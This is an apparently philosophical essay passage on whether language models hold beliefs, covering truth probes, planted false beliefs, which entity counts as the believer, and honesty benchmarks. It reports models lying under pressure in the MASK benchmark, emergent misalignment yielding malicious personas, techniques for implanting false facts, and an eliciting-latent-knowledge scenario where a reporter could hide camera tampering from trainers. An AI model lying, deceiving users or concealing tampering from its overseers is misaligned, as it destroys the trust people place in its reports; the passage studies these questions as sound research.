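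Burns and colleagues reported accuracy that was often over 80%. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple statements and their negations, the probes reached a very low penalty but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the probes are trained without labels and either end of their scale can be taken to mean "true". At two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not". At one of these layers, the average reading was 0.990 for the plain statements and 0.012 for the negated ones. These averages add up to almost exactly 1, but they don't distinguish true statements from false ones.

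More training wouldn't remove the underlying problem, because many things besides belief are coherent. The probability that a claim is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1. A probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" would therefore pass the test perfectly, as would one that tracked "true in a certain consistent novel". Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023.

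Because researchers train such a probe to give coherent readings, a coherent reading is not evidence that the model's beliefs are coherent. An incoherent reading is also hard to interpret. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) extends the method to several probes and groups of related claims, and notes that if the penalty for incoherence stays high, either the model has no beliefs about those claims or the probes have missed them.

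Uniformity isn't enough to identify belief either, because a probe that detects the word "not" would work on any subject. A lack of uniformity also wouldn't rule belief out. Herrmann and Levinstein include the condition for practical reasons and accept that a model might track truth piecemeal. Such a model would have beliefs of a sort, but no single state that represents them.

The criterion that comes closest to what we want from a belief is that the model uses the state. Researchers can test this by steering, which means altering an activation and watching what the model then writes. But models use many states that aren't beliefs. For example, to write "are" after "people", a model uses a state that represents the word as plural. To recognise a state that the model uses *as a belief*, we would need a full account of how beliefs combine with everything else to produce its text, which nobody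 has. The same true belief could help an honest model inform someone or a dishonest model mislead them.

### Faulty probes or inconsistent models

Bao and colleagues suspected that Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed the probes for a fault in the models. They trained probes on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six subjects with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with its post-trained version. Different kinds of probe gave nearly the same results on the better models. If the probe design hardly matters and the model does, the older models probably didn't represent truth consistently.

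The trend is encouraging for people who think models have beliefs, but success meant only ranking true statements above false ones more often than chance. Bao and colleagues also didn't test whether the models used the states the probes found.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion weights. Some of their statements were about invented places, drugs and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." No model could have learned anything about these. Probes with only two categories often confidently classified them as true or false, much as Americans gave opinions on an Act that didn't exist. In some settings, common probes did worse than asking the model.

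Adding a third category, "neither", helped. The survey researchers struggled to separate people who were torn from people with no opinion. A two-way probe has the same difficulty, since a reading of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure or that the probe can't classify the claim. A separate signal for "neither" could help identify claims on which a model has no view, although invented towns are only a stand-in for real gaps in its knowledge.

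The same study found that truth and falsehood occupy nearly two separate directions, scoring 1.93 on a measure where opposite ends of a single line would score 1. Older probes had therefore imposed a simpler structure than the models had. Steering along the new probe's "true" direction raised the probability of the right completion relative to a random one, and the effect was almost three times as large as the simplest probe's (0.439 against 0.155). A rival probe came close, at 0.411, but generalised badly to other subjects, so a state can pass the test of use and fail the others.

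Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. In large models they found strong accuracy, and steering reliably changed the models' later behavior. Probes trained on varied subjects found truth directions that held across those subjects. Coherence was only moderate, the weakest result of the four, so the study gives less support to the idea that a consistent set of beliefs lies beneath a model's inconsistent answers. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as those that define a belief by the role it plays.

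How incoherent a model looks also depends on how coherence is measured. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* found that its 12 models were close to coherent, but the same models looked less coherent when measured with a simpler type of probe. The paper treats all such readings as estimates of how strongly a model supports a claim, not as direct observations of a single true credence.

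Even a good probe may work only for certain tasks. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth directions are reliable mainly when a model has to recall a fact, and become unreliable when it has to work out intermediate results. A model can recall which county a bridge is in, but it has to work out whether the bridge can carry this lorry and its trailer in high wind, which is more like what the dispatcher needs to know. Explicitly asking a model to judge correctness also changes the truth direction considerably, so the internal state, like the answers, depends on the prompt.

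### Planting a false belief

A probe trained on true and false statements might detect whether a statement is true rather than whether the model believes it. Testing the probe on a false statement that the model believes would help distinguish these possibilities, and researchers can now deliberately create such false beliefs.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a made-up recent event, and some were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. The researchers compared writing a persuasive prompt, editing the parts of the network associated with the fact, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, written as if the claim were true.

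They then measured what they call belief depth. One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether the model applied the claim by asking it for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment costs. They tested whether the claim held up when challenged by telling the model that someone had trained it on something false, asking it to find errors in a text containing the claim, or having another model argue against it for four turns. They also used probes to check whether the network represented the claim internally the way it represents genuine knowledge.

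Prompting and document training both led the model to apply the false claims in its work, while editing mostly failed to do so. Only document training led the model to maintain the claims when challenged, and it often argued back with details from the invented documents. Plausible claims implanted this way also resembled genuine knowledge in the model's internal states. Claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

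When the probe treats a planted falsehood like a truth, and the model acts on it and defends it, the probe can't be detecting only truth. It might still be detecting something like whether the training text asserted the claim, which would normally go together with belief. The model's behaviour partly settles this, because a model that merely stored what its documents asserted needn't have used the claim to estimate a bakery's costs.

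A prompt can make a model appear to believe something without producing the other features of belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model in general to treat facts in its prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but under repeated push-back the model gave up these beliefs more readily than beliefs it acquired from training on documents about the particular fact.

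The gravity example is a difficult case for probes. The model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Fragmentationists would say the model had a different view for each task. Any single reading from a probe would leave out one of those views.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

Suppose the assistant tells the dispatcher that the bridge is safe, but a probe gives that claim a score of 0.1. The assistant may be misreporting its belief, or the probe may be measuring something else, such as how often old bridges appear in stories about collapses. It's also possible that the assistant has no belief about whether the bridge is safe.

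When a reading of a model's internal states predicts its other behaviour better than its answer does, the best explanation is that the model is misreporting. Prompted models in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues fit this description. They repeated the false claim and used it in their work, but it didn't look like knowledge in their internal states, and they often dropped it when challenged. The researchers say that such a model "knows" the claim is false. The model resembles Norby's listener, who talks as if a tooth were gold without believing it.

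To rule out a misreading, the dispatcher should test the probe on cases where he already knows what to expect. Its reading should reverse for "The bridge is not safe", stay the same under harmless changes of wording, and favor neither verdict for a bridge that doesn't exist. He should also include strong bridges with bad reputations, since a probe that rated those unsafe would be detecting reputation, not safety. If the probe passes, he could shift the assistant's internal states along the probe's direction and see whether the assistant's routes change.

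A probe might pass all these tests and still not reveal a settled opinion. Yang (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found that models took back a wrong answer only when their internal state, as they gave it, marked the answer as incorrect. Steering that state changed whether they took the answer back, so the models were using it. But the state often didn't match the knowledge the same models showed on simple factual questions. Such an assistant might have the right information about the bridge, fail to use it while answering, and internally mark its wrong answer as correct. Neither the answer nor the probe's reading would then express a lasting belief, and we would have to describe which information is available to the assistant in which situations, as Elga and Rayo do for people.

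### Whether internal evidence can overrule behaviour

An interpretationist can argue that probes never provide evidence of belief independent of behaviour. Researchers choose training statements that they expect the model to know about, and they expect this mainly because the model usually answers such questions well. They confirm that a state is belief-like by steering it and seeing how the answers change. If a state had no effect on anything the model wrote or did, nobody would call it a belief, however well it matched the facts. On this view, a probe is a useful way to predict behaviour, and when it conflicts with the whole pattern of behaviour, the probe is wrong.

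The opposing argument is that different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with the branches inside arranged differently. The assistant that consistently overstates the safety of one county's bridges might calculate 80% and add 15 points. Its answers about those bridges would match those of an assistant that calculates 95%, but the first assistant is exaggerating and the second is mistaken.

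A probe could tell the two assistants apart if the dispatcher calibrated it on other counties, where neither assistant exaggerates. It should then read 80% in the first assistant and 95% in the second. People came to trust thermometers in a similar way, because the readings agreed with what they could feel in clear cases, and they now believe a thermometer over a feverish patient who says he is cold. So even if we need behaviour to calibrate internal evidence, we can still trust that evidence over behaviour in a particular case.

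The method assumes that the state means the same thing in both places, as the condition of uniformity requires. Truth directions that do not carry over between recalling a fact and working one out suggest that it may not. Calibration also requires subjects on which the model's answers are orderly enough to show what it believes. A model that contradicts itself about one bridge but answers consistently about hundreds of others meets this requirement. If its answers on every subject were as disordered as the coin-tosser's, a probe might still separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal states, but nothing would show that the model took any of them to be true.

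## One inconsistent believer or many believers

When a language model gives conflicting answers in different conversations, some philosophers attribute the answers to different believers, each of which may be consistent. Similarly, if one engineer calls a bridge safe and another calls it unsafe, we conclude that the two disagree, not that engineers have no beliefs. Behavioural tests and probes don't settle by themselves whether a model is one inconsistent believer or many, because a researcher has to decide whose belief the results measure.

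### Candidates for the believer

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists three reasons why Chalmers rejects the weights as the believer, even though every conversation with a model uses the same ones. A model in this sense is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different contexts for one set of beliefs to describe it. The computer that runs the model is also a poor candidate, because it may work on many conversations at once, and successive messages in one conversation may go to computers in New York, Texas and California.

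An instance is a model together with one particular context, whichever computers run it. A thread is a series of instances, each continuing the conversation from the one before. Instances and threads differ only when a service changes models partway through a conversation, for example by sending a harder question to a slower model.

Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates for the believer, both based on personas. The believer might be the stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active, or whatever in the model produces that persona, wherever that persona appears. They reserve "persona" for a stable character that recurs, such as the helpful assistant, whereas a simulated character can be any part a model plays, even one it plays only once.

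Suppose an assistant calls a bridge safe in one answer and unsafe in another, without having learned anything new. Whether it has contradicted itself depends on what counts as the believer.

| Believer | Self-contradiction if the answers come from | Disagreement if the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One model, in any conversations | Two models |
| Instance | One model in one conversation | Two conversations, or two models in one conversation |
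| Thread | One conversation, whichever models wrote them | Two conversations |
| Persona within a conversation | One conversation, with no change of persona | Two conversations, or one conversation before and after a change of persona |
| Persona across conversations | One model in the same persona, in any conversations | One model in two personas |
| Simulated character | One character's lines | Two characters' lines, such as a cautious inspector's and a reckless driver's |

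The dispatcher got seven yeses and three noes in ten fresh conversations. These answers are a self-contradiction if beliefs belong to the weights, or to the assistant persona wherever it appears, but a disagreement between different believers if beliefs belong to instances or threads.

### Role play

People often explain a model's contradictions by saying that it plays characters, but the best-known defenders of this idea don't think the characters literally believe anything. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot doesn't settle on a character in advance. The text so far always fits many possible characters, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

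They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object while a person tries to guess it. If the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

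By analogy, the dispatcher's ten answers would be ten ways of continuing the same script before anyone had decided what the assistant thought. Shanahan and colleagues describe a language model's dialogue as "role-play all the way down". On their view, the underlying model has no beliefs and a character only plays the part of someone who has them, so the conflicting answers are not evidence of a confused believer.

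The regeneration test doesn't support such a general conclusion. It shows that the chatbot had not committed to one object beforehand, but on other questions it can be evidence of a commitment. If the dispatcher asks for the capital of France and regenerates the reply a hundred times, he should expect "Paris" every time. Shanahan and colleagues also note that an agent could commit itself by writing the object down in a hidden monologue, and models that reason before answering can now do this.

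Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a related picture called the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users mostly meet. Philosophers disagree about whether such characters can have minds. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the realist view that they can, and that these minds exist in the exchange between user and model. *Fictionalism about Personas* treats the characters as fictions that the model generates, and objects that realists can't explain how training would give a character mental states.

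They compare a chatbot's character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways who tried to predict Wilson's opinions would have no reason to end up agreeing, because nothing the ball does could correct them. But two users who make different predictions about a chatbot's character can ask it and find out who was right.

### Threads and the agent of the context

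Chalmers argues that when people talk to a language model, they are talking to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains his use of "virtual" with an online shopping cart. Computers around the world keep track of the cart, but it is still one cart that the customer can put things in.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting partner in a conversation is an illusion, because each step is a separate event that may happen in a different data centre. He compares the conversation to a medical practice where patients see a new doctor every time. A full transcript of the last appointment helps the new doctor, but doesn't make her the same doctor. If Birch is right, contradictory answers within a single conversation don't come from one lasting believer.

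*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that the comparison is fair only if the new doctor has the same brain and the same history of experiences as the old one. Beckmann and Butlin add that a model carries forward much more than a transcript, because it stores internal results as it processes each token and consults them when it produces later tokens. By their count, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 such connections to earlier tokens when it produces the 101st token of a text.

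Beckmann and Butlin describe a case in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". Claude represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the line, and this representation guided its choice of words. If another model had taken over after the first two words, it would have received those words without the plan and might have ended the line with "habit". For this reason, Beckmann and Butlin count a new mind when the model changes, whereas Chalmers counts one continuing thread. Suppose a fast model tells a dispatcher that a bridge is safe, and a slower model then says in the same conversation that it isn't. On Chalmers's view one thread has contradicted itself, whereas on Beckmann and Butlin's view two minds disagree.

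Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, would divide the conversation much more finely. He expects that a reply would stay coherent even if two models took turns writing its tokens, so he ties our interlocutor to the production of a single token. Such an interlocutor couldn't contradict itself, but only because it wouldn't last long enough to say "the bridge is safe", let alone act on it. It would also be too brief to have the pattern of behaviour that most theories require of a believer.

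Goldstein holds a view close to Chalmers's, because his argument for incoherence applies mainly to the agent of the model, not the agent of the context, which can read its earlier answers. In a comment on the Substack blog pauldfr, Goldstein calls it "misguided" to look for a single set of beliefs for a whole model. He compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if the best theory of geology includes them. He thinks the best theory of a chatbot's behaviour assigns roughly one agent to each conversation, with its own beliefs and desires.

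Consistency within a conversation can be weak evidence of belief, though. The assistant may say yes the first time by chance, and afterwards only because it can read its first answer. Goldstein recognizes this problem and compares such an agent to a "resolute" chooser, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Having picked A over B and B over C, this person then picks A over C, against their own preference. Goldstein leaves open whether the agent of a context has coherent beliefs set by its first choices, or incoherent beliefs that its earlier choices override.

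The dispatcher can test this by adding to the assistant's earlier turn an answer it didn't give, then questioning the assistant about it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes a similar test on versions of Llama 3.3 70B that the researchers had trained to play historical figures. They added to the model's earlier turn claims that the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false, then asked the model whether it was sure, since many experts disagreed. It stood by the claims only 14.2% of the time, so a model doesn't automatically defend whatever its side of the transcript contains.

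A thread's opinions can also drift. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens as a thread grows longer. According to AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), models that read conservative texts became more conservative, models that read progressive texts became more progressive, and more capable models often moved further. A thread that changes its view after reading something may be easily swayed, but it hasn't contradicted itself. However, an agent could also deny that its position had changed while making different choices than before. That conflict would occur within one thread, so treating each thread as a separate believer can't explain it.

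### Persona vectors

A thread, in Chalmers's sense, lasts as long as the conversation, even if the character in it changes completely. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the possibility that a new character is a new mind, because researchers can now locate characters inside models. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a personality trait. Steering a model along the direction for "evil" changes its answers on almost every subject.

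Researchers found these vectors while trying to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in general. A model trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files also began to say that it would invite Hitler to dinner. The training contained nothing about dinner guests, so Beckmann and Butlin infer that the malicious character was already available in the model and that the training made it easier to reach. On this view, one set of weights can produce contradictory opinions, depending on which persona is active.

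Counting characters would be hopeless if they were endlessly varied and shaded into one another. Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged each role's activations. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, though it took nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the space these dimensions define contains a few regions that models tend to return to and resist leaving. The best candidates are the helpful assistant, the evil persona and perhaps "Aura", Chalmers's name for the supposedly conscious character that some users report having awakened. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for such a space promising but limited, and the evidence for separate regions partial.

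They also ran a small experiment on how a persona persists. After a long conversation had turned Qwen 3 32B into an Aura-like character, they asked it ten times who it was, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored activations from its earlier turns towards the assistant, without changing a word of the conversation, and it called itself a language model in all ten replies. So the model's persona depends at least partly on its stored activations.

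The case for treating a persona as the believer is that its opinions are consistent with one another. Suppose a user gradually talks the assistant into being a conspiracy theorist who thinks that engineers have sabotaged every bridge in the county. Its later answers are much easier to predict from the conspiracy theorist's beliefs than from the assistant's. Beckmann and Butlin counter with the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain, but whom people still consider the same man. The conspiracy theorist also has full access to what the assistant thought earlier in the conversation, and it would be odd for a new mind to begin with another's memories.

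The wider version, which treats one persona as a single mind across all conversations, has the opposite difficulty, because its conversations share no memories. It also makes contradictions common. If one user reports that the bridge has closed and another reports that it has reopened, the same mind believes both reports. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than one person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the difference. But this reply doesn't apply to the dispatcher's ten conversations, which began with identical contexts and the same question, so that only chance led to seven yeses and three noes.

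### When extra believers explain something

A defender who can add believers whenever answers conflict can excuse any inconsistency. Even the coin-tossing machine would count as many consistent believers, one for each toss. Keeling and Street illustrate the problem with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do by attributing beliefs and desires to her. But he can predict it equally well by supposing that Roberta wants to keep the game going and knows what the queen is like, which also explains what happens when Roberta stops playing. Since the minds of Roberta and Callum explain as much as those two plus the queen's and the bard's, we should count only two.

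The dispatcher can apply the same rule by counting candidates as separate believers only if beliefs mostly agree within each candidate and differ between candidates. To test whether each conversation is a separate believer, he can ask several questions that depend on the bridge's strength in each one, then check whether two answers agree more often when they come from the same conversation than when they come from different ones.

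| What produces the answers | Agreement within a conversation | Agreement between conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation settles on a view, and 70% settle on "safe" | 100% | 58% |
| Each answer is a separate draw, with a 70% chance of "safe" | 58% | 58% |
| Every conversation firmly holds the same view | 100% | 100% |
| Coin tosses | 50% | 50% |

The 58% is the chance that two independent answers are both "safe" (0.7²) or both "unsafe" (0.3²). Only the top row justifies counting one believer per conversation. Even then, an assistant that repeated its first answer would produce the same figures, so the dispatcher should copy the conversation just before the first question and ask each question in a separate copy. If the assistant has already reasoned about the bridge, the copies share that reasoning, but none contains another's answers. Smolin and Wilder's experiment used this branching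 design. About half the variation in the answers was associated with the reasoning already written, so conversations in those two models differed from one another but did not fully settle the answers.

The test for a change of persona must be broader, because such a change should affect many opinions together. Sokol and colleagues pressed models into agreeing that the Earth was flat. If a model's manner, values and other opinions had shifted at the same time, one could say that a different persona had taken over. If only its opinion about the Earth's shape had changed, saying that the model gave way to pressure would explain the change just as well as positing a second believer.

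Sturgeon and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a role brings its own beliefs. A model playing Charles Darwin will say that a substance called the aether carries light waves, as Darwin's contemporaries thought. The researchers gave models fifteen historical personas and used probes to measure how far such outdated claims moved from 0, the average reading for false statements, towards 1, the average for true ones. Training on 300 answers in character moved the claims by only 0.05 in Llama 3.3 70B, although the model adopted the identity almost perfectly. This looks like the case of Roberta and the queen, in which one believer plays a part.

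Emergent misalignment had a deeper effect. It shifted falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the misaligned model defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. But misalignment training changes the weights, so this compares two models and doesn't show that one model contains two believers.

In an intermediate case, a more thorough method of character training produced characters that defended their outdated beliefs 62% of the time, while the probe readings rose by only 0.12. An interpretationist could count such a character as a believer, but a representationalist would hesitate because most of what the network represents as true has stayed the same.

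Sturgeon and colleagues' probes read the model's activations on statements in the user's turn, but the results didn't change significantly when the statements were scored as part of the model's own turn. This check matters because, in another of Beckmann and Butlin's experiments, the model's persona had almost no effect on its activations during user turns, so probes that read only those turns might have missed the persona's effect.

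None of these candidates explains contradictions within one reply. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered Schwitzgebel's periodic-table question with iron and then cobalt, the model and the conversation stayed the same, and there was no sign of a new persona. A defender has to explain that case some other way, for instance as a performance error or a change of mind.

Beliefs that appear in every conversation raise the reverse problem. The dispatcher needs to know only which model he will be using to predict that a conversation tomorrow will put Paris in France. By Goldstein's own standard, the best theory of the behaviour seems to attribute this belief to the model. Goldstein could answer that the weights are a common cause, like a teacher shared by two pupils who both know that Paris is in France, and that we don't need to posit a third believer made of both pupils. An instance includes the weights,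 so it has whatever general knowledge they supply as well as what it has read in the inspection report, which is not in the weights. Explaining why the assistant sent this lorry over this bridge requires both kinds of information.

### Many believers or one fragmented believer

A fragmentationist can describe the same ten conversations as one believer with two fragments. But this description fits the seven yeses and three noes badly, because cues in the context are supposed to determine which fragment is active, and the ten contexts were identical. If the answers had varied with whether the prompt mentioned danger, fragments would have been the better description, since the dispatcher could have predicted which one would be active.

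David Lewis and the assistant also differ in memory. Lewis could remember on the train what he had believed on Nassau Street, and a good enough cue could lead him to combine his two pictures of Princeton. The assistant can't recall one conversation during another unless the service copies notes between them.

The dispatcher may also want to hold the assistant to what it said. If he writes "Yesterday you told me it was unsafe", an agent that exists only within one conversation could correctly reply that another agent told him so, while a single believer with fragmented beliefs would have to accept the statement as its own. People hold individuals responsible only for what they themselves did, so whom he can reproach depends on which kind of believer he is addressing. Who pays for the lorry doesn't, since the firm is still liable if the route was chosen in a different conversation.

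Both accounts predict that a rational assistant will reconsider when the dispatcher shows it the other answers. If the instances are one believer, that believer has conflicting beliefs and has to give one up. If they are many believers, one could reasonably stand firm if it had better evidence than the others, but instances of one model that have read the same inspection report have the same evidence and the same abilities. An instance that said yes and learns that three in ten others said "unsafe" therefore has no reason to trust its answer more than theirs, and should become less confident.

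The one-believer and many-believers views differ about what should happen after a correction. Once Lewis had corrected himself, the correction would have lasted wherever he went. The assistant may settle the question for the rest of a conversation, but the next ten conversations will again produce about seven yeses and three noes, because the weights haven't changed. This favours separate believers, though a single believer who forgot every correction would behave in the same way. Beckmann and Butlin mention the television series *Pantheon*, in which an engineer's captors run several copies of his uploaded mind at once and wipe their memories every night. Viewers may find it natural to say that all the copies are him. Someone who thinks so can say the same of the assistant, but must then accept that one believer can hold both that the bridge is safe and that it isn't.

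## Whether honesty requires a determinate belief

The dispatcher may never settle which entity, if any, believes that the bridge is safe. He still wants the assistant to be honest with him, and most people think of honesty as saying what one believes. If the assistant has no settled belief about the bridge, it is unclear what its answers would have to match to count as honest.

Suppose a user asks an assistant in 100 fresh conversations, all with the same context, whether a ten-tonne lorry can safely cross a bridge. The assistant answers without qualification each time, saying yes 55 times and no 45 times. Clearer wording, more reasoning and a probe have all failed to reveal a steady opinion. In the next conversation the assistant says yes, and the user wants to know whether that answer is honest.

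### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) calls a system truthful if its statements are true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Suppose a dispatcher asks an assistant whether a bridge is safe. He can check whether the answer is truthful by comparing it with the bridge's condition, but to check whether it is honest he has to compare it with the assistant's belief. An assistant that believes a forged report and repeats its false claims is honest but not truthful. One that believes the bridge is unsafe but, to please him, says it is safe is dishonest, even if the bridge turns out to be sound.

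Their definition of honesty requires a system to believe every claim it states. An assistant with no opinion on whether the bridge is safe breaks this rule by saying yes, and would also break it by saying no. But the rule doesn't require an opinion on every question, so the assistant could stay honest by making no claim about the bridge.

Evans and colleagues nevertheless recommend that rules for AI systems target truthfulness first, partly because it was unclear in 2021 what beliefs, if any, systems like GPT-3 had. A developer who wanted a system to lie undetected could build one so hard to interpret that the concept of belief barely applied to it. An honesty rule could also encourage delusion. If a system gets more reward for stating a falsehood, and the rule requires it to believe whatever it states, training may lead it to believe the falsehood.

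They therefore define an AI "lie" without mentioning belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. They also propose a standard against *negligent falsehoods*, statements unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still be unacceptable if it expresses far more confidence than is warranted. By this standard, a flat yes is hard to defend if the evidence makes the bridge only 55% likely to hold.

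But honesty requires more than truthfulness. If nobody has inspected the bridge since a flood, nobody can check the assistant's answer, so the dispatcher has to rely on the assistant to disclose whatever evidence it has.

### How MASK treats a missing belief

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Its four-step test uses 1,500 examples, each concerning a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

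1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement.
2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model neutrally about the same claim three times. If the claim is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out which answer each reply commits to, if any. "Some people say" counts as no commitment.
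4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the neutral answers. If they conflict, the model has lied.

Ren and colleagues don't count a response as a lie if the model evades the question under pressure. They also don't count a lie if the model's neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, and instead record that it has no belief. Their hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic labels 86.4% of the time.

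Among the best-known models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Those models are now old, but researchers kept using the test, including in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). To check that the falsehoods were lies, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether it had told the truth. Its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases. This is weaker support than it seems, because the follow-up is itself a low-pressure question, much like the ones used to establish the model's belief.

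The benchmark would usually classify the 55% assistant as having "no belief". If its five neutral answers were independent, all five would agree only about 7% of the time (0.55⁵ + 0.45⁵). An assistant that said yes 90% of the time would also fail the check in about 41% of tests. In about 2% of tests, the 55% assistant would happen to answer no five times. If it then said yes under pressure, the benchmark would record a lie, although nothing about the assistant had changed.

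The main honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model can score well by having few consistent beliefs. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, lied least, in 13.1% of cases. But it was openly honest in only 13.9%, and in the other 73% it evaded, refused or had no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was openly honest in 47.6% of cases, more than any other model, but it scored lower because it lied more often. Ren and colleagues recognized this problem and repeated the analysis without the "no belief" cases. Larger models still tended to lie more, but the link was weaker. The link disappeared under a stricter measure that counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts.

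Leaving these cases out of the count of lies also assumes that a model with no consistent belief does nothing dishonest when it states something firmly. Suppose the assistant says yes 55% of the time when the dispatcher asks neutrally, but 95% of the time when he adds that the firm will lose a contract unless the lorry crosses. The contract has no bearing on the bridge's strength. The dispatcher can see this change by comparing the two rates, without deciding what the assistant believes. If the bridge is unsafe, the extra yes answers come close to lies as Evans and colleagues define them, because they follow someone's interests instead of the facts.

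In one of MASK's six categories, Ren and colleagues skip the neutral questions and assume the model believes the facts stated in its private instructions. That is reasonable when the instructions are plausible, but a model can also work from a premise without believing it.

### Deception without a contrary belief

Ward and colleagues (2023) proposed a definition of deception that applies to machines. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other to believe the claim, the claim is false, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. They count an agent as believing a claim if it accepts it. Its behaviour can show this when it acts as it would if it had observed that the claim was true, and would act differently if it had observed that the claim was false.

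The dispatcher can test which claim the assistant accepts by comparing its answers with and without added information. When he adds that an engineer has just certified the bridge, the assistant always says yes. When he adds that the engineer has condemned it, the assistant never says yes. Without either message it says yes 55% of the time, which matches neither pattern, so it accepts neither claim. If the bridge is unsafe and the assistant meant him to think otherwise, it deceived him even though it did not believe the bridge was unsafe. However, an assistant that tells the same dispatcher yes in one conversation and no in the next shows little sign of aiming at either result, so its inconsistency casts doubt on its intention as well as its belief.

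| Standard applied to the flat yes | If the bridge is safe | If the bridge is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Meets it | Fails it, negligently if the assistant could have known |
| Honesty as stating only what one believes | Fails it | Fails it |
| MASK | Usually "no belief", so no lie | Usually "no belief", so no lie |
| Deception as defined through acceptance | No deception | Deception, if the assistant aimed to make him believe it |

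### Eliciting latent knowledge

One could also try to find out what a model knows without relying on the answers it tends to give. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating the machinery in a building. A predictor works out what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the series whose video looks best. Some series would replace the diamond with a convincing fake. The video would look fine, but the predictor must have taken the swap into account to predict it correctly.

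The proposed remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply the right answers only for scenes they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers perfectly. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's information into human terms, while a *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would conclude. They disagree only when the video would fool people, which is when an honest report matters most.

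Christiano and colleagues considered using consistency to tell a translator from a human simulator. Suppose the actions include a harmless-looking step that the predictor knows often leads to tampering with the camera. After that step, the predictor puts tampering at 49% and the diamond being safe at 1%, and treats the two as independent, so the diamond will appear safe about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the step thinks tampering and safety equally unlikely, so whenever the diamond appears safe, that person thinks the two explanations about equally likely. A human simulator would therefore report tampering about 25% of the time and a safe diamond about 25% of the time, but almost never both, although independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. Trainers could penalise this pattern. But a human simulator could learn to look for such patterns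 and adjust its answers to hide them, so coherent answers wouldn't prove that a model was translating.

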